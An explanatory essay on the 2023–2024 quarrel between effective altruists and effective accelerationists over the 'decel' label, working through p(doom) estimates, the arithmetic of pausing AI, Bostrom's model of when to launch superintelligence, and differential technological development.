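# The effective altruist argument that views on AI depend on risk estimates, not on tribe

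## How effective altruists came to be called decelerationists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Part of the movement works on risks from artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023, supporters of rapid AI development began calling effective altruists "decelerationists", or "decels", meaning people who want technology slowed. In 2023 and 2024, writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where effective altruists debate, answered that the word misdescribes the disagreement. They said that most people on either side want the benefits of technology and want to avoid a catastrophe, but differ over how likely advanced AI is to cause one.

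### Effective altruism and AI risk

Scholars at Oxford first developed the concept of effective altruism, and its early adherents concentrated on extreme poverty. The movement's introduction to itself, *Effective altruism in depth*, presents a method of choosing causes by looking for problems that are large, neglected and possible to make progress on, then for good solutions that others have missed. Insecticide-treated bednets, a stock example, can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. The method does not dictate a single cause, and no central body decides for everyone. Some effective altruists work on malaria and some on factory farming, and according to the movement's *Frequent questions & honest objections*, not all of them focus on future generations.

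Effective altruists came to focus on AI through the same reasoning. The leading AI companies are trying to build systems at least as good as human beings at every task, and many forecasters expect them to succeed within a decade. Such systems could bring abundance to everyone if people handle the change well, but if they handle it badly, a tiny elite could end up with most of the power, or humans could lose control of the systems and have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. The problem also looks neglected. *Effective altruism in depth* counts a few thousand researchers working on alignment, the task of making sure that AI systems further human values, against hundreds of thousands or more working to make AI more powerful. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now, raises the stakes further, because extinction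 would also prevent all later generations from existing. But the case does not strictly depend on longtermism, since people alive today would be among the victims.

Effective altruists were slow to accept that AI was a serious risk. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Open Philanthropy, the movement's richest funder (now called Coefficient Giving, and a funder of Justen's own employer), was sceptical at first. In 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote a sharply critical post about the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the idea that AI might kill everyone. The foundation made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it. Yudkowsky's views changed even more. Around 1998 he thought humanity should reach the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence runs away from ours, as fast as possible. He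 then tried to work out how to design a benevolent AI, never found an answer that satisfied him, and by 2023 was calling for AI development to shut down. Both men changed their policy after changing their minds about the danger, which is what one would expect if the EA argument is right, although two people are a small sample.

Much of this argument took place in public. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. The EA Forum opened in 2014, according to its *Effective Altruism Forum* page, with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that also runs the movement's conferences.

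The term "existential catastrophe", which recurs on both sites, means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war from which humanity recovered would not qualify, however terrible. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page quotes a note from the institute Bostrom founded at Oxford, explaining that "humanity" in this context does not mean *Homo sapiens*.

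The other term is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. Estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives figures of 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear war. Some of the variation may come from different definitions of doom, because some people count only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, estimates 10% to 20% but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". That is a difficulty for the argument that these estimates explain what people think should happen to AI.

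### Effective accelerationism

The people who popularised "decel" called themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement in May 2022 in a post that Jezos later admitted was half a joke, and the name was a jab at effective altruism. The founders were hostile to effective altruism before they had the name. In a Twitter audio discussion, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that they had met online, "started ripping on EAs and AI safety", and "bonded over that". Fortune (2023) reported that Forbes revealed Jezos in December 2023 to be Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI hardware startup Extropic.

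In July 2022 Verdon, writing as Jezos, and a fellow founder known as Bayeslord published the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which reflects Verdon's background in physics. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy, and that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has become better at this. They regard life, evolution and intelligence as successive results of that tendency. They see capitalism as another result, in which firms and states compete, resources flow to those useful to civilisation, and the market as a whole behaves like a form of intelligence.

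From there they argue against regulation. They say a regulator sees only part of a chaotic system, works from a crude model of it, and tends to suppress the variety that adaptation depends on in order to make the system easier to control. They cite a theorem from population genetics that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance of fitness within it. They conclude that the free market should find the uses of each new technology, and that people should help the process along towards what they call the "technocapital singularity". They describe this as following the "will of the universe".

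One reader replied underneath with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil. The reply is fair. Even if matter does tend toward some outcome, that gives nobody a reason to help it along, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the physics without a separate judgement about what is worth having.

Jezos and Bayeslord want intelligence and consciousness to grow, and profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They think minds will have to move into non-biological hardware to reach the stars, and they recommend working directly on the technologies that would bring this about. They dismiss the worry that the machines that replaced us might be intelligent but feel nothing, arguing that such "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones in evolutionary competition, but they give no evidence for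 this. Their indifference to biology alone separates e/acc from effective altruism less than it might seem to, given how Bostrom's institute used the word "humanity". They differ more sharply from effective altruists in trusting competition to produce successors worth having.

Many people who put "e/acc" next to their names online had no such programme in mind. The New Atlantis quotes one anonymous follower who advised only that people build something, whether a family or a spaceship. In their more serious moments, the founders said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called this work valuable "reliability engineering" but added that "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" should still lose.

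Many accelerationists, in the broad sense of anyone who favours faster AI development, have nothing to do with e/acc. They reason from economics or medicine, arguing for example that if AI can find a treatment five years sooner, patients who would have received it will die during a five-year delay. The "progress studies" movement, which the economist Tyler Cowen and the businessman Patrick Collison started in 2019, takes a similar view of progress beyond AI. So does the related "abundance" movement, whose supporters want to clear institutional obstacles to clean energy, housing and scientific research. Someone who wants AI for the sake of patients has a reason to slow down on learning that the danger is serious, since the patients must survive AI to benefit from it, whereas an e/acc supporter who would be content with any sufficiently intelligent successor to humanity may not.

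### How the label spread in 2023

The quarrel reached a wider public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which does not mention effective altruism, was published on 22 March. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The signatories said explicitly that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general", and they looked forward to a "long AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Musk and the AI pioneer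 Yoshua Bengio, and the total later passed 31,000.

Yudkowsky wrote in Time that a six-month pause was not enough. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it while continuing to build the technology. Justen describes a backlash from two directions. Researchers who studied bias and other present harms of AI asked why speculative dangers were getting the attention, and a new pro-technology coalition called those dangers fantasies. E/acc gave that coalition a vocabulary. The New Atlantis suggests that e/acc appealed to people well beyond AI because many technologists were tired of a decade of public criticism of their industry and heard the same reproach in the warnings about AI.

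The best-known statement of the position is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) published on 16 October. Much of it is the ordinary economic case. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, with the rest going to society, and says that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. But a section headed "The Enemy" groups "deceleration" with "de-growth" and "depopulation" as parts of a nihilistic wish for fewer people and more suffering. "Existential risk" is the first name listed for what Andreessen calls a campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life". The manifesto ends with a list of patron saints, the first of whom is @BasedBeffJezos.

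Critics remembered Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This reasoning holds only if AI will not itself kill people on a comparable scale, since a full count would have to include those deaths too. Andreessen evidently thinks it will not, and tells the fearful that their fears are unwarranted, but he never argues for this in the manifesto and instead attributes the fears to resentment.

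A month later, on 17 November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Two of the four remaining directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had EA ties. Toner was a policy researcher, and McCauley sat on the board of an EA charity in Britain. The other two were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo. Hundreds of employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter calling on the board to resign, and Altman was back within days.

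Many people on Twitter immediately blamed effective altruism, and much of the press described Altman's removal as a fight between EA and e/acc. The evidence for this was thin. Some staff reported arguments inside the company about whether it was developing AI safely enough. But Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and another executive told employees that the cause was a breakdown in communication. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a polemic against both movements, calls the framing of EA against e/acc a "trap" because it leaves out the many people who work on AI's present harms and belong to neither.

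The picture stuck anyway, and so did the word "decel". In its plain sense, it meant someone who wants AI development to go more slowly, which described anyone who had backed the March letter. E/acc supporters also used it to criticize a person's attitude to progress. Fortune explained decels as people whom e/acc supporters "deem to be hindering progress", and The New Atlantis described them as proponents of a passive, overly cautious approach to the future. When Jezos declared that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death", a request to delay one kind of AI system became hard to distinguish from a wish to end economic growth. Effective altruists who objected to the label mostly objected to the criticism of their attitude. The word has since become less tied to them. Justen dates e/acc's peak to 2024, after which its hostility to regulation passed into the pro-Trump wing of the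 technology industry. A later 404 Media headline, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, applied the insult to Donald Trump.

### The thesis

Effective altruists replied with a descriptive claim and a normative one, and a person could accept either without the other. The descriptive claim is that people's positions on AI follow from their risk estimates. If that is right, most views about how fast AI should go are conditional, meaning that their holders would change them if a stated estimate, such as p(doom), changed. A supporter of the March letter who came to put the risk at one in a million would stop asking for a pause, and an admirer of Andreessen's manifesto who came to put it at one in five would start asking for one. What people have said and done can be evidence for or against this claim.

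The normative part of the argument is that people should first ask how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, then decide from the answer whether to speed it up or slow it down, whichever camp that puts them in. Evidence that most people pick a side based on who else is on it would count against the descriptive part of the argument, but not against the normative part.

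## Does a person's estimate of the risk settle their position on AI?

### Probabilities in place of labels

In December 2023 Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, complained that people on Twitter were mostly arguing about who belonged to the right tribe. Bensinger thought they would do better to exchange concrete claims and probabilities, and posted a chart for them to fill in as a snapshot of their views. Most of it concerned "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People gave a probability for each of these statements:

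- STEM+ AI is physically impossible.
- It will exist by 2035.
- It will exist by 2100.
- Within ten years of its being built, AIs will be able to disempower humanity.
- Within ten years of its being built, they will actually do so.
- The first STEM+ AI will do so within three months.
- If AI wipes out humanity and colonises the universe, the future will go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better.
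- With enough technical knowledge, humanity could build vastly superhuman AIs that reliably produce very good outcomes.
- Researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem to prevent world-endangering AI.
- Technical research does more than policy work to prevent AI catastrophes.
- Governments will generally handle AI risk reasonably.
- Never building STEM+ AI would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy.

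If people's positions on AI follow from their risk estimates, a reader should be able to work out from those estimates whether someone wants AI slowed. Sometimes this is possible. One LessWrong commenter put the chance of AIs disempowering humanity within ten years at under 1%, and the chance of researchers solving enough of alignment at over 99%. The commenter was wary of a pause because it would allow time for safety work they thought unnecessary.

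Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, is harder to classify, because Tang's forecasts were hopeful but don't show whether Tang wanted AI to go faster or slower. Tang gave STEM+ AI a 99% chance of existing by 2035 but a 1% chance of existing in 2100, expecting human scientists to improve so much that AI would no longer outdo them. Tang was also confident about alignment and governments. Another participant, who did not expect people to recognize the danger soon enough to keep the risk below 10%, questioned this confidence. Tang answered that officials act quickly once a specific harm to society appears, which would allow more time for alignment.

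A post on LessWrong made a similar complaint about the words "optimist" and "pessimist". The press had applied them to LeCun and Bengio after an exchange between the two. LeCun had urged scientists who did not believe in extinction scenarios to speak up, and Bengio had replied that nobody yet knew how to design powerful AI that would be safe. Bengio had supported open-source software all his adult life, but thought that open-sourcing future AI systems would be like giving everyone dangerous weapons. The word "pessimist" does not convey this combination of views. When a reader objected that optimists simply think AI will go well, the writer asked what probability the reader gave to that and, separately, whether the reader supported open-source AI, regulation or a pause. The writer evidently did not think that the reader's position on those policies would follow from the probability alone.

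Émile Torres is a hostile critic of both e/acc and longtermism, but supports the effective altruists on the main point. Torres's Truthdig article, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, treats the two movements as rival branches of the same family and says their most significant difference is how dangerous they think AI is. Verdon, for example, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at zero or nearly zero. But Torres adds that most accelerationists are libertarians, who would say that even if the danger were real, the free market would handle it best, since a thousand good AIs could counter a bad one. A person who believes this could accept a high p(doom) and still oppose regulation. To support regulation, they would also have to change their mind about whether competition makes AI safer.

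### The argument and the step it leaves out

Effective altruists argue that nearly everyone has the same aims, and that people disagree about how fast to develop AI because they estimate the risk differently. *Winning the power to lose* (Grace, 2025) is the best later statement of this argument. After Altman returned to OpenAI, the journalist Kevin Roose announced that those in favour of going fast had won, and Grace asks what they would have won. If a dog that wants to stay alive escapes from its owner onto a road, whether it has won depends on how safe the road is. Grace also recalls a childhood car journey spent refastening a little brother's seatbelt each time he undid it. Grace was ahead when a van hit the car, so the brother was wearing his seatbelt and survived. Most struggles for power are different, Grace says, because the winners gain at the losers' expense. But if AI kills everyone,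 the people who wanted to go faster will be no better off than the people they defeated, and if people abandon AI over an imaginary danger, both groups will lose the benefits.

This argument gives each side a persuasive reason to want to be right, but it does not show that people who agreed about the danger would agree about how fast to develop AI. Grace did not expect a crash but thought one likely enough to justify a seatbelt, which takes almost no effort to wear. Delaying AI could have serious downsides, so people also have to decide how much safety would make the delay worthwhile.

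### A worked example

Commenters on Grace's post supplied most of the figures for doing this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put deaths at about 0.7% of the population a year, and another commenter, Logan Riggs, rounded this to 1%. Suppose that only people now alive count, that they count equally, and that AI would prevent all these deaths if it arrived safely. A two-year delay then costs 1.4% of them their lives. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay is worth it only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 1.4 percentage points. In general, delay pays when

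*risk × share of the risk that delay removes > yearly death rate × years of delay.*

Two people can agree on p(doom), and on what lives are worth, and still disagree about a pause because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the accelerationist side, put the risk of AI directly causing human extinction within 30 years at 4%. A two-year delay would be worthwhile if it halved that risk, lowering it by 2 percentage points, but not if it cut the risk by a tenth, or 0.4 points. These reductions are illustrative, but the commenters did disagree along these lines. Greenblatt thought that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a half, or maybe a third. Barnett doubted that even a long delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount, because safety researchers learn from putting AI to use, which a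 pause would interrupt.

P(doom) does limit how much a delay can help, since a delay cannot remove more risk than there is. On these assumptions, anyone who puts the risk below 1.4% should reject a two-year delay, however well the researchers use the time.

Assumptions about who counts matter even more. Greenblatt, who is mostly a longtermist, would accept a year's delay to reduce existential risk by 0.002 percentage points if the only downside were deaths in the meantime. Greenblatt raised the figure to 0.1 to account for the chance that a war or pandemic during the delay would leave AI in worse hands. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that societies would endorse something closer to 0.01. The table applies each threshold to the same 4% risk.

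| Basis for the threshold | Cut in risk needed for a two-year delay | Delay halves the risk (saves 2 points) | Delay removes a tenth (saves 0.4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs's rounded death rate, 1% a year | 2 points | Break-even | Don't delay |
| Greenblatt's death rate, 0.7% a year | 1.4 points | Delay | Don't delay |
| Greenblatt, allowing for other dangers, 0.1 a year | 0.2 points | Delay | Delay |
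| Habryka's guess about societies, 0.01 a year | 0.02 points | Delay | Delay |
| Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost, 0.002 a year | 0.004 points | Delay | Delay |

The highest threshold is 500 times the lowest, whereas Riggs's own p(doom), about 10%, was only two and a half times Barnett's. Someone can also have a low threshold without any concern for the distant future. Riggs said that a person who cared mostly about their own young children would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by 0.1 points, or possibly 0.02, because children are so unlikely to die in any given year.

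The original argument still holds at the extremes, but between them the risk estimate alone settles much less. A person who thinks the risk is one in a million has no reason to support even a six-month pause under any threshold in the table. At a risk of one in five, a six-month pause would be justified, using Greenblatt's death rate, if it removed about a fiftieth of the danger.

### Values and appetite for risk

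Before anyone did the calculations, Barnett had written that people who agreed on every forecast could still disagree because of their values. They could differ, for example, about how bad it would be if a delay let their ageing parents die when faster medical progress would have saved them. Barnett gives little weight to people who may never be born, since their existence depends on our choices. Barnett also thinks that AIs capable of long-term planning would probably matter morally, even if their preferences looked bizarre to us, and so does not much mind whether humans or AIs inherit the distant future.

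Greenblatt replied that even someone who wants to satisfy preferences of every kind should care a great deal about which AIs take over, because some of the resulting worlds could be many orders of magnitude better than others. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Barnett's point about parents. However, Barnett later told Greenblatt that their core disagreement about a pause was probably a factual one about how much risk a delay would remove. Someone making the same case for acceleration on the EA Forum would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. Both positions depend on how much a delay would reduce risk, even though the labels would put both people firmly on one side.

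Other accelerationists do not share the first premise of the argument. One commenter on Grace's post, lumpenspace, thought it quite likely that AI would end humanity's time as the most intelligent species, but did not regard this as doom. For lumpenspace, doom meant a universe with no intelligence in it, which they thought was more likely without advanced AI. Lumpenspace would not vote for a pause even with a higher estimate of the danger to humans.

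Another objection, from Adam Kaufman, is that people vary in their appetite for risk. Some would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that served human ends. Others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even if the alternative were utopia. Riggs answered that the gamble can usually be postponed, so someone willing to accept even odds today should prefer better odds next year, unless they are likely to die before then. This answers the objection for most healthy people, though a terminally ill patient could reasonably refuse to wait.

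Knight Lee, another commenter, pointed out that some people see the danger of AI but race to build it anyway because they think an adversary would otherwise build it first. Lee thought this disagreement, too, was mostly factual and concerned how bad the adversary's victory would be. Grace (2026) disputes the racers' reasoning in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

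### Can anyone estimate p(doom)?

All of this assumes that people have a probability to reason from. Jason Crawford, who founded the progress organisation The Roots of Progress, questioned that assumption in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine. He said that effective altruists treat putting a probability on any assertion as almost a duty. People in the progress movement, he said, are more likely to refuse on some questions, such as P(doom), because they involve too many "unknown unknowns".

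Collier also doubts the number, because people mean different outcomes by "doom" and because a number can give a false sense of rigour. But Collier does not accept that the risk is unknowable. Most of the arguments that the risk is real start from technologies that exist today and concern the next few years or decades, so refusing to judge them amounts to saying that nobody can predict anything useful about AI progress. One could say instead that the case against doom is overwhelming, but that would be an ordinary factual claim that people could argue about.

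Collier has the better of this, I think most readers of the exchange would agree, because Crawford goes on to recommend policies.

Crawford wants developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, but opposes licensing computer chips or requiring an agency to approve each model. Those recommendations make sense if the danger is small enough for testing to handle, and would look reckless if the chance of disaster were one in two. Crawford has therefore made a rough judgement of the risk without giving a number. But Crawford also opposes licensing partly out of fear of government surveillance, and a higher estimate of the risk might not remove that fear.

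A person's p(doom) also depends on what they expect governments and companies to do. Riggs specified p(doom) "given our current trajectory", but many people leave this out. Imagine two people who both say 5%. The first expects governments to impose a pause and would say 15% otherwise, while the second thinks a pause would make no difference. They disagree about whether a pause would help, even though they gave the same number. To learn what either wants, one would have to ask for their estimates of the risk with a pause and without one.

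### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the fullest attempt to do this arithmetic. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch went well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining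 life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety work reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

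If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch once the risk is down to about 19%. Someone who starts from a 5% risk should therefore launch at once, while someone who starts from 20% should wait eight months and someone who starts from 50% should wait more than nine years. The wait is shorter if safety work goes very fast, because the risk soon falls far enough, and it can also be shorter if the work goes very slowly, because waiting then barely reduces the risk.

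The death rate in this model seems too high. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. The difference reverses the advice in the earlier example, where safety work would halve a 4% risk in two years. Launching immediately is best at Bostrom's death rate, but waiting about two years is best at 0.8%.

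Changes in values also reverse the advice, even when the risk estimate stays the same. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year. In the basic model, it is best to launch at once. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once. Adding a modest aversion to gambling with one's remaining years brings back a delay of about four years.

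Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause between building it and deploying it. Safety work would probably go fastest early in that pause, when researchers could study the actual system. For many parameter settings, the best plan is therefore to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Test results during the pause can shorten or lengthen it. A medical breakthrough that let people live much longer without superintelligence would favour a longer wait, and a more dangerous world would favour a shorter one. The old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, even if they all agree about the risk.

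In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits only half of the paper's plan, which is to move quickly and then pause. Bostrom also warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. For instance, a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

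When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on LessWrong, readers made the more serious complaint that counting only existing people all but decides the answer in advance. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and found the results very sensitive to the change. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In a 2003 paper he had counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

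## Why someone can favour technology and still want AI slowed

Accelerationists often treat a request to slow AI as a sign of hostility to technology in general. In a July 2023 post, a contributor to the EA Forum's debate on pausing AI argued that this view rests on a "bucket error", which means lumping several different things together and reasoning about them as one. The term comes from Anna Salamon, whose example is a little girl who thinks that being a writer means spelling words correctly. When she misspells one, she hides in a closet and insists that she didn't, because she believes the mistake would mean she can't be a writer.

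The post argues that people go wrong when they judge AI by their view of technology in general, whether that view is favourable or not. Some are wary even of AI that works as intended, because they distrust social change. Others are confident about AI because earlier warnings about technology proved wrong. But "technology" covers ploughs, controlled fire, hair clips, computer viruses and the glucose monitors that keep people with diabetes alive, which have little in common except that they tend to increase what people can do. The writer thought technological progress as a whole had done more good than harm, but did not think this told anyone how AI would turn out. One could just as accurately call AI a weapon or, once it matches human abilities, an "alien mind", and either category would suggest a different forecast. The writer also complained that enthusiasts leave nuclear and chemical weapons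 out of their list of technologies, and so never have to ask whether restricting those held the world back.

One commenter mostly agreed, but defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb, like "lying is bad". Such rules have exceptions, but anyone who thinks they have found one should want strong evidence. This commenter did not count AI as an exception, having seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to an AI catastrophe. Another reader replied that a person could keep the rule and still find the danger unacceptable. If AI has a 90% chance of bringing abundance and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, it will probably be good, like most technologies, but 10% is far too high when so much is at stake and changing course would be so hard. The first commenter still thought AI might well be the best technology ever, but agreed that the risk was too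 high and supported safety research and careful regulation.

A third reader defended the broad category by arguing that more examples make an estimate more reliable, and that nobody yet has an artificial general intelligence to test. This reader compared building one to a bone marrow replacement, which may kill two patients in three but is still the right choice for someone who will otherwise certainly die. However, extra examples help only if they resemble the case in question, and we can learn little from ploughs about a machine that can make plans. The medical comparison also works only if the patient cannot wait for a safer operation, which supporters of a pause dispute.

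Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, describes one kind of strong evidence that could justify an exception for a particular technology. His *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) explains that markets make a technology safer when customers can see the danger and bear it themselves. After three crashes within a year, the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure. Someone who favours technology could therefore trust markets to make aircraft safer without trusting them to do the same for AI.

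### Differential technological development

Effective altruists had a name for this selective attitude long before anyone called them decels. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" (DTD), which he described as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and hasten that of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His 2019 rewording, which Nielsen quotes, replaces "implementation" with "development" and gives priority to slowing technologies that raise existential risk and hastening those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies.

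The idea rests on Bostrom's view that a ban probably could not stop the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. His reasons were that too many states act independently, surveillance is limited, and some technologies need no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere could be fatal.

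His second, more hopeful premise was that even if people cannot stop a technology, they can affect how fast it arrives, and so perhaps which of two technologies arrives first. He wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many powers had weapons based on it. In biology he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

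Bostrom counted a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe in itself, because humanity would never reach its potential, so his caution did not come from a dislike of technology. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and he attributed most of the danger to advanced technology. But he also thought humanity had no chance of avoiding such a disaster without that technology.

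Nielsen thinks bans are more useful than the first premise implies. House locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have blocked or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Monopolies can also slow the spread of a technology. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and Nielsen thinks this might take well over a decade. Because the most powerful AI systems need many advanced chips, they are easier to control than a technology that anyone could develop in a shed. A pause might therefore gain some time even if some developers evaded it.

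An EA Forum explainer written for Convergence Analysis describes how later writers widened the idea. Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which for AI means that work on safety should outpace work on capabilities. Some writers also used a seemingly broader term, "differential progress", and the explainer proposes a definition of it that covers changes such as the spread of democracy, if these reduce risk. It notes that all these principles concern only risk, so slowing a technology that was very slightly risky but would greatly improve people's lives would fit the definition, yet could still be a mistake. The wider versions also allow for someone who wants technology itself slowed. The essayist Tomasik considers technology risky on average and tentatively suggests advancing the social sciences faster than technology.

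Most effective altruists who use the idea want something narrower. In a 2024 exchange in Asterisk, Collier used it to reject the view that society can only speed up or slow down progress as a whole. Society could instead put more effort into vaccines for neglected tropical diseases and less into tools for making bioweapons. Collier said that effective altruists' worries were mostly confined to AI and gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. Crawford, speaking for the progress movement, agreed that technologies don't all have to speed up or slow down together. If they are right, we learn little from hearing someone called a decelerationist until we know which technologies they would slow.

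### Defensive acceleration

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a name that could compete with e/acc. His essay *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) calls it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The essay presents d/acc to effective altruists as a "re-branding" of differential technological development and to e/acc supporters as a more selective kind of e/acc. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) admired the essay because it did not simply call for stopping, slowing down or going faster.

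Buterin is uneasy about any argument for slowing technology, because delay holds back gains like the last century's rise in life expectancy, which was so large that even the world wars look small beside it. But he does not think the damage from progress repairs itself. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He therefore wants people to choose technologies that make defence easier than attack, including vaccines, air filters, secure software and infrastructure that can survive without long supply chains. Where defence is easy, he argues, people can remain safe without handing power to a central authority. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect its unusually decentralised government.

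In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing, partly because it would help to enforce regulation. He would also have accepted a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused to join controls on nanotechnology, if failing to act would probably lead to an existential catastrophe. Buterin, by contrast, distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power and hope it will be used wisely. He ran nine small Twitter polls asking whether people would prefer a single group to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years for it. In every poll, the majority chose to wait. Two people could agree that a technology is dangerous and should be slowed, but disagree about whom to trust to slow it.

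A LessWrong reader objected that people had years to fix all the problems Buterin gave as examples of successful repair, such as smog and ozone depletion, whereas a superintelligence might leave no time for a second attempt. Others doubted that AI would favour defence at all, since it may be easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation.

Buterin (2025) says in *d/acc* that the most compelling argument against his first essay was a similar one from the AI safety community. The argument is that if strong AI is only a few years away, there is no time to rely on defensive technology alone, and governments must also slow the dangerous kind. He therefore asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and strong AI might be five years away. His first answer was to make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause, starting with users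 and extending to the companies that develop and deploy the systems.

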